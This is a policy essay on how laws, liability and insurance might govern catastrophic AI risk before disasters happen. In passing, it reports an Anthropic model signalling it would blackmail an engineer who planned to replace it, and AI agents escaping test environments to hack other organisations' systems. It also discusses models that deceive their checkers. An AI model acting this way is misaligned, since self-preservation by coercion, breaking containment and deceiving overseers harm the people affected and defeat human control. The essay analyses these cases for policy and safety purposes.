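The case for SB 53 rested mainly on forecasts and laboratory tests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes three tests, none of which injured anyone. Students in a classroom exercise at MIT used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Researchers set a drug-design system to look for toxic molecules, and it produced 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. An Anthropic model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and indicated that it would blackmail him.

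The committee acknowledged the weakness of such evidence. It quoted the International AI Safety Report, the work of nearly 100 experts, on the "evidence dilemma", which is that rules based on limited evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave too little time to prevent the harm. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he had similarly written that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he wanted rules based on an analysis of what AI systems could actually do. He and the bill's author therefore agreed that California should act before a disaster, but disagreed about what evidence would justify it.

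The sponsors of New York's AI safety bill also cited forecasts, along with findings from OpenAI. According to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, the company had found that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. The sponsors also listed misuse that had already happened, including scams run from Cambodia and surveillance of citizens in China.

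The two main sponsors of the Illinois bill gave different reasons for it. Senator Mary Edly-Allen told the Illinois Senate Democrats that it would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Representative Daniel Didech said harms had already occurred, citing an AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack on a town's water utility that used AI. He also alluded to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release to the public (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

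SB 315 came after a shooting, a cyberattack and Mythos. These events may have won votes, but they explain little of what is in the law. Illinois took most of its provisions from California, which had enacted them nine months earlier based on forecasts and tests. The timing makes SB 315 easy to mistake for a response to the events.

Most American AI laws respond to harms that have already occurred. State legislators introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026 and adopted 280, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026). The largest group of new laws dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of people. Only a small minority of laws address catastrophe.

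Some of the companies concerned supported these laws, as aircraft makers did in the 1920s. Anthropic backed SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois bill. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules but thought matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction. Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Industry associations were less supportive, and California's legislators met some of their objections by weakening SB 53. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped in negotiations. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the industry heavily influenced those negotiations.

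### Mythos and the escaped agents

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Trout and colleagues describe as able to find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic limited access to it. The Trump administration later used export controls to restrict two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Mythos was a warning shot in the broad sense, but the government responded with an existing power over exports and created no new regulator.

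Some people want outsiders to approve models before release, which none of the three state laws requires. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the Illinois law, told Dougherty that the next step would be outside evaluation of whether a model was ready. Developers still decide for themselves whether to release a model, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

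By then the industry had a second kind of warning. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. In one case, OpenAI's agents took over user accounts on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and searched the site for weaknesses. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists other episodes, including unexpected contact with US government websites. Critics of the companies blame poor security, while others fear that agents could begin to pursue aims of their own. Either explanation would give a regulator reason to ask how the companies contain their tests.

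The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had questioned both companies about how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Act might not cover the stage at which these agents escaped.

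The European regime therefore came before the escapes, but the first prominent attempt to enforce it came after them. The Commission had held its powers for only a few weeks when the incidents became widely known, so nobody can tell whether it would have acted had they not occurred.

### Promises that a state can enforce

The American laws make a company's own safety framework legally binding, and the state attorney general can seek a fine if the company violates it. California also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

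But the company writes the framework. California sets no standard for how safe a model has to be, and a company can change its commitments if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Illinois audits will check only whether a company follows its own plan. Wisor pointed out that a company could do everything it promised and still release something dangerous. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. An agreed standard, like the one engineers wrote for American boilers in 1914, could address both complaints.

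The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and Illinois can charge $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest to which the main duties apply, earns

$500 million / 8,760 hours ≈ $57,000 an hour

so it takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. The largest developers do so much faster. The European maximum of 3 percent is about 11 days' revenue for a company of any size above €500 million. The Commission can also keep a model off the market, which is much closer to what a boiler inspector could do.

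California passed its law on reporting AI incidents before any catastrophe, but the law may collect few reports of near misses. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's website without physically hurting anyone would count only if it fit the fourth kind. Legislators narrowed the definition to reduce opposition. The reports are confidential, and the state will publish only an anonymous summary each year, with the first due by January 2027.

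The state laws also may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and the Justice Department set up a task force to do so the following month.

Older laws may expose companies to larger penalties than SB 53 does. In October 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for more than 43 million violations of the state's consumer protection law. That is about $580 a violation, but the total is 25,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. Meta says it will appeal. Lawyers expect states to bring similar cases against AI developers, although such cases usually begin after someone has been harmed.

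### Insurers ask to leave

Most companies that use AI still have some "silent" cover for it under their ordinary policies, as many once did for cyber losses. Insurers have begun to remove it. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked regulators to approve AI exclusions.

The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, has produced three generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, the kind that pay when a business injures someone. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes them. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage, and harms such as libel. A narrower one removes cover only for libel and similar harms. The third removes cover for injury and damage caused by a firm's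 products or finished work. Suppose a shop's chatbot libels one customer and gives another advice that makes him ill. The narrow exclusion would leave the shop covered for the illness, but the broad one would leave it with no cover for either.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators approved more than 80 percent of such requests. An insurer may choose not to use an approved exclusion for fear of losing customers. Worldwide cyber insurance prices fell for the thirteenth quarter in a row in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that insurers were still competing hard for business. But an executive at the cyber insurer Resilience told Claims Journal that many insurers had "really tapped their brakes" after the Hugging Face episode.

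CSIS argues that insurance has become the most important regulator of American AI, and that it regulates mainly by withdrawing cover. A firm may avoid a product it cannot insure, but CSIS's evidence so far consists mostly of insurers' applications to exclude AI from policies, which do not show how many businesses have given up an AI project for lack of cover. An insurer that excludes AI also has no reason to inspect it the way Victorian insurers inspected the boilers they covered.

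### New policies and their standards

A smaller group of insurers now sells explicit cover for AI. In June 2026 CFC, a specialist insurer, added it to seven kinds of policy. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that its own staff evaluated. Beazley asks customers how they govern their AI before covering them. Armilla's policies, which Lloyd's underwriters backed in 2025, can pay if a system performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has written its own standard for AI agents and combines it with audits and insurance, much as Hartford combined inspection with boiler cover.

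These policies are not based on a common test. General standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, cover how an organisation manages AI but do not specify how reliable a system must be. Each insurer therefore decides for itself what counts as a good system. This may work for a mortgage tool, where the insurer can compare the tool's decisions with what later happened to the loans. It is much harder for an agent that can use any website or program.

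Rapid improvement in AI also makes past claims less useful for setting prices. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete on its own doubles about every four months. On that trend, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy and 512-fold over three years of claims. Damage need not grow at the same rate, but an insurer would be setting next year's price from claims involving much weaker systems. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use current performance tests in place of a loss history.

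They also report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments, so one faulty model could cause claims from many customers at once. For now, they advise excluding losses from a failure at the model's supplier. A firm with such a policy would be covered for its own chatbot's mistakes but not for a supplier failure, the event most likely to hurt it and its competitors together.

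The new cover is small. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer, which is 2.5 to 5 percent of the property damage at which California considers an incident catastrophic. The model developers have more cover, but not enough to pay for their existing lawsuits. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim that it had infringed authors' copyright, which Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) calls the largest copyright settlement in history.

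When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover. Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) also reports that Anthropic has promised to compensate some other parties without any upper limit, and that insurance did not fully pay for its copyright settlement over books. The settlement is better evidence about insurance, because the company's cover fell short even in an ordinary dispute.

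### What the first loss history contains

Insurers have some AI losses to study. One study compared the harms in 713 recorded AI incidents with those in 249 lawsuits. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that deepfakes and copyright claims lead, while businesses that merely use AI barely appear.

Counts like these show which kinds of harm come first. To calculate a rate, an insurer also needs to know how many systems were in use and for how long, just as calculating the rate of boiler explosions requires a count of boilers. Trout and colleagues try to address this by comparing an index of incidents with an index of usage, though they list biases in both.

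Other counts differ on who is at risk. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) describes a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found more than 700 American lawsuits about generative AI between 2020 and 2025 and concluded that firms using other companies' AI tools bear most of the risk. Ryan, Baptista and Lee (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, write in *AI Litigation Roundup* that the first wave of lawsuits was against model developers and that the current one increasingly concerns the organisations using the tools. The study of 713 incidents may have captured the earlier wave. Gallagher Re's partner on the report sells AI insurance and benefits if users feel exposed, but the law firm's account supports the report's conclusion.

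Court records leave out a large share of what goes wrong with AI. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares recorded incidents with US federal court opinions. Failures and limitations of AI systems themselves, the category closest to an agent leaving its test environment, made up 261 incidents (26 percent) and had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 15 percent of incidents but about 5 percent of opinions.

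The loss history for AI is uneven. It is fullest on copyright, where rich companies face well-organised opponents, and on fake images, where victims can see the harm. Families have also sued over deaths they connect to chatbots, so claims for physical injury are no longer hypothetical. There is very little on sabotage or loss of control. More years of deepfake claims would barely help an insurer estimate those risks, just as records of ordinary house fires did not help American insurers price the Chicago fire of 1871.

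Demand for insurance seems to follow experience with AI too, as it did among flood victims. A survey by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, found that firms that had had a serious AI incident tended to be more interested in buying cover, as did the heaviest users. This suggests that insurers could face adverse selection.

### The reverse of British boilers

British manufacturers and insurers were inspecting boilers by the 1850s, but Parliament did not set technical rules for factory boilers until 1902. With AI the order is reversed, at least for catastrophes. Europe and California had laws in force before there was a large market for AI insurance. None of the four laws requires developers to buy insurance, whereas the Price-Anderson Act required reactor owners to do so.

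Fressoz attributed France's early boiler rules mainly to how few owners they upset, and something similar may be true of AI. The main duties in the American laws apply only to the handful of developers with enough revenue and computing power to qualify, and some of them were already publishing their own safety frameworks. The businesses that use AI are more like Britain's mill owners, too numerous and varied for one rule, and the laws' duties on catastrophic risk fall on the developers instead.

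Insurers may still be ahead of the law in inspecting AI systems. Munich Re has already tested systems before insuring them, while the first compulsory audits of large developers in Illinois do not begin until 2028. But those insurers are examining mortgage software and customer-service agents. No insurer has agreed to cover in full the losses of the companies whose models worry legislators most.

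## Harms that allow no recovery

Insurers limit their cover for AI developers partly because a single accident could cost more than the insurers own, and a worse accident might leave no one alive to insure. An unrecoverable harm is one after which the affected society cannot restore itself, compensate victims or apply the lesson. Londoners could rebuild in brick after the fire of 1666, and Congress could rewrite the drug law after the elixir deaths, because most of the people who could learn from those disasters survived them.

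### When the first error is final

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some of the physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They could not find out by trying, so they calculated beforehand that it would not. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) counts this as the first existential risk that people created, meaning one that, if it happened, would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The test counts even though the fire turned out to be impossible, because the physicists could act only on what they knew.

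Bostrom argues that societies learned to manage other dangers through repeated experience with disasters such as epidemics, earthquakes, the Chernobyl accident and the Bhopal gas leak. When a danger can strike only once, people cannot wait to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it, so they have to act on foresight and accept the cost. He expects people to do too little of this, because nobody has ever seen such a disaster and because whoever pays to prevent one shares the benefit with the whole world. People also sometimes fail to prevent what they foresee, as with the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

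The conclusion follows almost by definition, so the logic is hard to dispute. The disagreement is instead about whether AI could cause harm of this kind, and whether it would first cause lesser harm that people could learn from.

Google DeepMind accepts the argument. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the company's plans for AI that can match the top 1 percent of skilled adults at most mental work. For ordinary risks they favour "observe and mitigate", which means releasing a technology in stages, collecting reports of what goes wrong and then tightening the rules. They reject this approach for severe harm, meaning harm big enough to hurt humanity significantly. A fatal crash by a self-driving car would not qualify, since human drivers cause such crashes all the time. Shah and colleagues leave it to society to decide the threshold.

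Precaution then faces the evidence dilemma that California's legislators also cited. As a compromise, Shah and colleagues propose working now on dangers that could plausibly come from the next few increases in scale, and putting off more speculative ones, such as those peculiar to superintelligence, until there is more evidence. This compromise suits a company that wants to keep building AI, which is not in itself a reason to reject it.

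### Whether a warning would come first

The compromise depends on what the DeepMind researchers call approximate continuity, the assumption that AI capabilities will not make sudden large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If that is right, systems able to do limited damage should appear before systems able to do unrecoverable damage. The agents that escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations are consistent with this, since nobody is known to have died.

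A simple model shows how much a warning is worth. Suppose useful warnings come *w* times a year on average, unrecoverable harm comes at an average rate of *c* a year, and society needs *T* years after a warning to remove the danger. The chance that it succeeds in time is

*w*/(*w* + *c*) × e<sup>−*cT*</sup>

The fraction is the chance that a warning comes before the harm, and the other factor is the chance that the harm does not arrive during the response. With a warning every five years, a harm rate of 2 percent a year and a five-year response, the chance of completing the response before the harm arrives is 82 percent. If the response takes 15 years, as London's first fire insurance offices did, the chance falls to 67 percent. If the response still takes five years but people act on only three warnings in 13, the share of major Swiss floods that changed policy, it is 63 percent. The frequencies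 of warnings and harm are invented, and the calculation rests on the generous assumption that the response removes the danger completely.

The time available to respond may be the weakest point. Shah and colleagues assume that AI capabilities will improve smoothly as computing and research effort increase, but not necessarily over calendar time. They think it plausible that AI systems will speed up AI research, which would leave very little time to notice a problem and fix it. They propose using AI to speed up safety research as well.

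Nuclear history suggests that a leading AI project cannot count on a long pause near the end. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. In one, Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. He concludes that rivals would stay close behind a leading AI project, so its developers should not leave safety work until just before they build the most powerful systems.

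A warning also helps only if people notice it. If the danger is a system that deceives the people checking it, they may never notice its early failures. Small accidents are therefore good evidence that a danger exists, but seeing none does little to rule one out.

The remaining objection is that early rules may target the wrong danger. The DeepMind researchers cite American airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. But deregulation mainly removed controls on fares and routes, the part of the 1938 law that protected existing airlines, and left the safety inspectors in place. Recombinant DNA is a better example, since the early rules were probably too strict about laboratory bacteria and ignored weapons. The NIH could loosen its guidelines, which limited the damage, whereas France kept its formula for boiler thickness for 37 years. The objection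 is a stronger reason to make early rules easy to change than to have none.

### What a firm expects to pay

Liability works before a loss if a firm takes care because it fears having to pay. Shavell's model showed that this fear weakens when the harm exceeds the firm's assets, and for very large harms it almost disappears. Take a firm worth $50 billion whose work carries a 0.1 percent chance each year of doing $5 trillion of damage:

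Expected damage: 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion a year

Expected payment by the firm: 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year

The firm bears 1 percent of the cost of the danger it creates. A precaution that halved the chance of disaster would be worth $2.5 billion a year to society but only $25 million to the firm, so the firm would turn it down if it cost $100 million.

The firm has even less reason to limit the size of a disaster. Suppose an emergency system would leave the annual chance of a disaster at 0.1 percent but cut the damage from $5 trillion to $500 billion. Society would save an expected $4.5 billion a year, but the firm would save nothing because either disaster would bankrupt it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, writes in the magazine Noema that a company has no financial reason to care about harm beyond the amount that would ruin it.

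Insurance would cover little of the damage. Trout estimates that a single company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover. With that cover, the firm in the example could pay $70 billion, or 1.4 percent of the damage. Even all the spare capital of American property and casualty insurers, about $1.1 trillion, would cover only 22 percent.

Trout nevertheless argued in 2025 that the largest AI developers were not judgment-proof. He asked whether each firm could survive a $20 billion claim, and found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have to ask their investors for the money. But he chose $20 billion because insurers could plausibly cover it. The damage in the example is 250 times as large, and none of these firms could pay for it in full.

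If a harm is unrecoverable, the size of the fund set aside for it does not matter. Insurance moves money from people who had no loss to people who did, and a disaster that ruined everyone would leave nobody able to pay. Money is also useful only while someone can sell food, medicine or building materials. No court would be open to hear a claim, and since everyone knows this in advance, the prospect of a lawsuit does not deter anyone.

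A charge collected in advance could still make firms more careful. Trout suggests that the government could collect premiums for disasters that nobody can insure and spend the money on safety, which he acknowledges would in effect be a tax. In the example, the fair premium is $5 billion a year, a tenth of what the firm is worth. If the true chance of disaster were 0.01 percent, the premium would be $500 million. Nobody knows how to choose between such figures, so a government would set the tax largely by judgement.

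### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil assumes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Since nobody could sue after such a disaster, he proposes that courts make companies pay for the risk of one when they cause a smaller accident.

Suppose an AI agent escapes a test and does $10 million of damage to a hospital's computers. Under Weil's scheme, the company would pay the $10 million whether or not it had been careless. It would also pay punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish or deter, for the much larger harm it had risked. Weil would award these only to the extent that precautions sufficient to prevent the hospital accident would also have reduced the larger danger.

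The arithmetic shows what the scheme needs. Let *q* be the yearly chance of the uninsurable disaster, *H* its cost, *y* the most the firm can pay, and *s* the expected number of smaller accidents a year with the same cause. The part of the expected harm that the firm ignores is *q*(*H* − *y*), so each small accident has to cost it an extra

*D* = *q*(*H* − *y*)/*s*

With the figures from the example, *q*(*H* − *y*) is $4.95 billion. If there is one small accident a year, the punitive damages for each should be $4.95 billion, which the firm could pay. If there is one every ten years, they should be $49.5 billion, almost everything the firm has. If there is one a century, they should be $495 billion, and the firm is judgment-proof again. Punitive damages can therefore be fully effective only if small accidents are about a hundred times as common as the disaster.

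In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which summarizes his article, Weil concedes that his framework would not work very well if the people running AI companies expected warning shots to be rare. He also sees a danger that companies would work hard to eliminate small accidents without doing much to prevent a large one. The damages formula would then reward them for eliminating the accidents that serve as warnings.

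American law would have to change as well. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for awarding them over harm that was risked but never happened. Courts also cannot announce a rule before they have a case, so he would prefer legislation, including a duty to buy liability insurance before training or releasing an advanced system, with more cover for more dangerous abilities. A company that could not find an affordable policy could not go ahead. This requirement would work even if no accident ever happened, though the insurer would care only about losses up to the limit of its policy.

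Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung support liability but think it should mostly fill gaps until regulation is in place. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, because liability directly addresses the problem that AI developers put other people at risk. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance without liability will probably not make companies bear their costs. That is true of ordinary harms, but the case for regulators is stronger when harms are unrecoverable, because a regulator can act even if no smaller accident has given anyone a reason to sue.

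### A compulsory mutual

Trout would make insurers do much of the regulator's work. He proposes a law requiring the few largest developers to insure against the catastrophic accidents that ordinary policies exclude. They could not use pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because these are too dependent on their owners to restrain them. He hopes the developers would form a mutual insurer. Liability would follow the nuclear model, in which victims need not prove negligence, claims go to a single company, and total liability is capped.

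Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that a mutual would be stricter than other insurers. Each member would pay for the others' mistakes, so members would have reason to inspect one another, share safety research and protect the industry's reputation. If the companies refused to form one, the government could push insurers into a joint underwriting company, a dedicated pool for cover that nobody would otherwise sell. Trout's employer sells AI insurance and would benefit from a larger market.

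The plan's main strength is that it puts an inspector in place before anyone is hurt. Trout also cites studies of pollution insurance, which suggest that cover for frequent small spills sometimes makes firms more careless, while cover for large oil spills and leaking storage tanks makes them more careful. But tanks and tankers had failed many times in the industries studied, so insurers could learn which kinds were dangerous.

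The insurer's incentive to prevent very unlikely disasters also looks weak. If the mutual covered $20 billion of the $5 trillion loss, a precaution that halved the 0.1 percent chance would save it an expected $10 million a year, and save society $2.5 billion. Trout's better argument is that an insurer takes care because it fears its own ruin. He cites the European rule that insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A 0.1 percent risk is a one-in-1,000-year event, so an insurer could satisfy that rule while holding no capital for it, and lawmakers would have to require more.

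The nuclear precedent is also only partly encouraging. The pools of 1956 inspected equipment before any serious accident, but the utilities founded their mutual, and the institute whose grades it uses, only after Three Mile Island. An AI mutual would need the same cooperation from a few fierce rivals that had not yet had such an accident, and their inspectors would see one another's secrets. Trout also concedes that insurers struggle with losses caused on purpose. That would limit what a mutual could do about terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, one of the dangers legislators mention most.

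### Would insurers make AI safer?

Critics of the insurance approach think cyber insurers have already tried it and failed. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, point out that in 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to help the cyber insurance market grow, hoping it would spread good security. The market grew, but insurers could not easily tell a well-protected network from a badly protected one, so most set premiums by a client's revenue and industry. A client that spent more on security saw little change in its premium.

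Schwarcz and Wolff, both academics, expect worse with AI because companies hide many of their failures, the technology changes quickly, and nobody agrees on which safeguards work. In a companion piece, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, they add that insurers can save money more easily by keeping evidence from people who might sue than by preventing accidents. Cyber insurers did this by sending in lawyers early, which sometimes kept the insurers themselves from learning which defences had failed. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require reports, audits and tests from the start.

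Trout replies that every new risk lacks a loss history, and that AI is easier to examine than early reactors were. An insurer can hire people to attack a live AI system and find its failures, which would have been expensive to do with a reactor. He adds that cyber insurers now monitor their clients better. He thinks even crude premiums would help, because they would rise as a developer did more business and so slow the race between companies. He agrees about the lawyers, and proposes transparency rules and no-fault liability so that insurers would gain less from hiding evidence.

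Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, take a third position, predicting that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated because ordinary policies already cover many of its risks and explicit AI cover will grow as cyber cover did. They may be right about the market, but a large market could develop even if everything Schwarcz and Wolff say about safety is true.

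Trout's argument is more convincing for narrow products such as mortgage tools, but his critics are more convincing on catastrophes. Shah and colleagues write that attacking a model can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that more research is needed to relate this to the overall risk. An insurer would need that research to set a price from test results. Crude premiums based on revenue would not reflect the risk either, since two developers with the same revenue would pay the same even if one was far more careful. Both sides favour compulsory disclosure, which would give regulators and insurers some of the information they now lack.

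### Imagined losses and federal money

Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and his colleagues want the Treasury to run a yearly data call for AI, modelled on its terrorism data call, in which insurers would estimate the cost of an imagined catastrophe. They argue that existing war games, including some by the research organisation RAND about losing control of AI, don't produce systematic cost estimates. The government can compel answers that a private exercise could not get. Carpenter and his colleagues report that more than 700 insurers may have taken part in the 2017 terrorism data call, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a 2023 exercise at Lloyd's.

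Scenario analysis requires no past losses, and writing the scenario may be its most useful part. To describe how an AI system could shut down a power grid, officials have to work out each step, and they can then look for the one that would be easiest to block. The loss estimates can also expose gaps in coverage. The estimate for one terrorism scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, was more than $240 billion, but the federal terrorism insurance programme covers losses only up to $100 billion a year.

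The exercise is less useful for unrecoverable harm. Insurers count insured losses, so past a certain size they would just report losing everything they have. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off others, but reply that a biological or cyber attack would cause kinds of loss that insurers already know. They also think underwriting discipline would play down implausible disasters and calm exaggerated fears. This is doubtful because the data call leaves out how likely a scenario is. It also requires nothing of AI developers, who would have to make the changes.

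CSIS recommends preparing a layered federal backstop, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, for AI losses that strike many insured firms at once. Its stated aim is to speed up American adoption of AI, which it thinks a lack of insurance will slow. A backstop pays after a loss, so it doesn't prevent disasters on its own, and firms that expect a rescue could become less careful. The government could attach safety conditions, as Senator Anderson did in 1957. But after an unrecoverable disaster, the government could pay claims only to the extent that it had survived.

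Two of CSIS's other proposals would do more before a disaster. One is a national database of AI incidents, modelled on American aviation's safety reporting system. It could help insurers price ordinary risks and might reveal small failures that precede large ones. The other is for governments to license independent organisations to check companies' AI systems against auditable standards. CSIS thinks this would address insurers' greatest difficulty, which is that they cannot see which models their customers use or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist.

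### Permission before the work

Audits and licences can be required before any loss occurs, but they can still come too late if they apply only when a company sells a product. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that dangerous abilities may appear during training, and that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods before releasing them. They want audits and safety records from the earliest stages of development, with a federal body to certify the results. One of the four authors works for Hugging Face.

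Inspections can become a formality. Researchers found that nuclear governance in Japan before Fukushima encouraged people to follow every procedure while overlooking uncomfortable facts. An auditor who checks only whether an AI company kept its own promises could overlook such facts in the same way.

A licensing authority would go further, because it could refuse permission. It might ask for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe, which engineers call a safety case. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds, one showing that the system lacks the ability to do the harm and the other showing that expert attackers failed to get past its safeguards. The first is more persuasive but will become harder to make as AI improves. DeepMind uses such tests to decide when to add safeguards, and it judges the results itself.

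A national licence also applies only within one country. Shah and colleagues note that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a less cautious rival races ahead. Hatz reports an argument that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers felt vulnerable. Several of the works she reviews propose controlling advanced computer chips as governments control uranium. Critics reply that AI is harder to detect and that private companies do much of the development. Chips are physical objects that few firms can make, so the comparison with uranium fits training the largest models better than copying a finished one.

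### Which older mechanisms still work

Many of the institutions that handled earlier dangers needed survivors, and some did not.

| Mechanism | Earlier example | Could it work before an unrecoverable harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Prices from a loss history | Fire insurance | No |
| Compensation | Claims after Three Mile Island | No |
| Investigation after a disaster | The Comet airliners | No |
| A stalled bill that passes after a disaster | Oil spill law, 1990 | No |
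| Learning from a loss elsewhere | French boiler rules, 1823 | Only from a related, smaller disaster |
| Learning from routine losses | Electrical testing in the 1890s | Only if small and large harms share a cause |
| Calculation and deliberate tests | The Brookhaven study, the melted BORAX-I reactor | Yes |
| A voluntary pause | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes, if everyone observes it |
| Permission before use | Boiler permits, drug approval, reactor licences | Yes, if inspectors know what to look for |
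| Compulsory insurance | Price-Anderson | Partly, as a condition of starting work |

Several mechanisms that still work had advantages that AI regulators may lack. The DNA pause was short and involved scientists who mostly knew one another. The American government already controlled reactor fuel, and French boiler inspectors knew that excess pressure was the danger to test for.

Calculation may be the hardest method to apply to AI. The physicists of 1945 could compare the heat that burning air would produce with the heat it would lose. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for whether a trained AI system will keep doing what its developers intend, so a licensing authority would have to rely mainly on tests. Tests can reveal dangerous behavior, but a system that passes might still fail in a situation the testers had not thought of.
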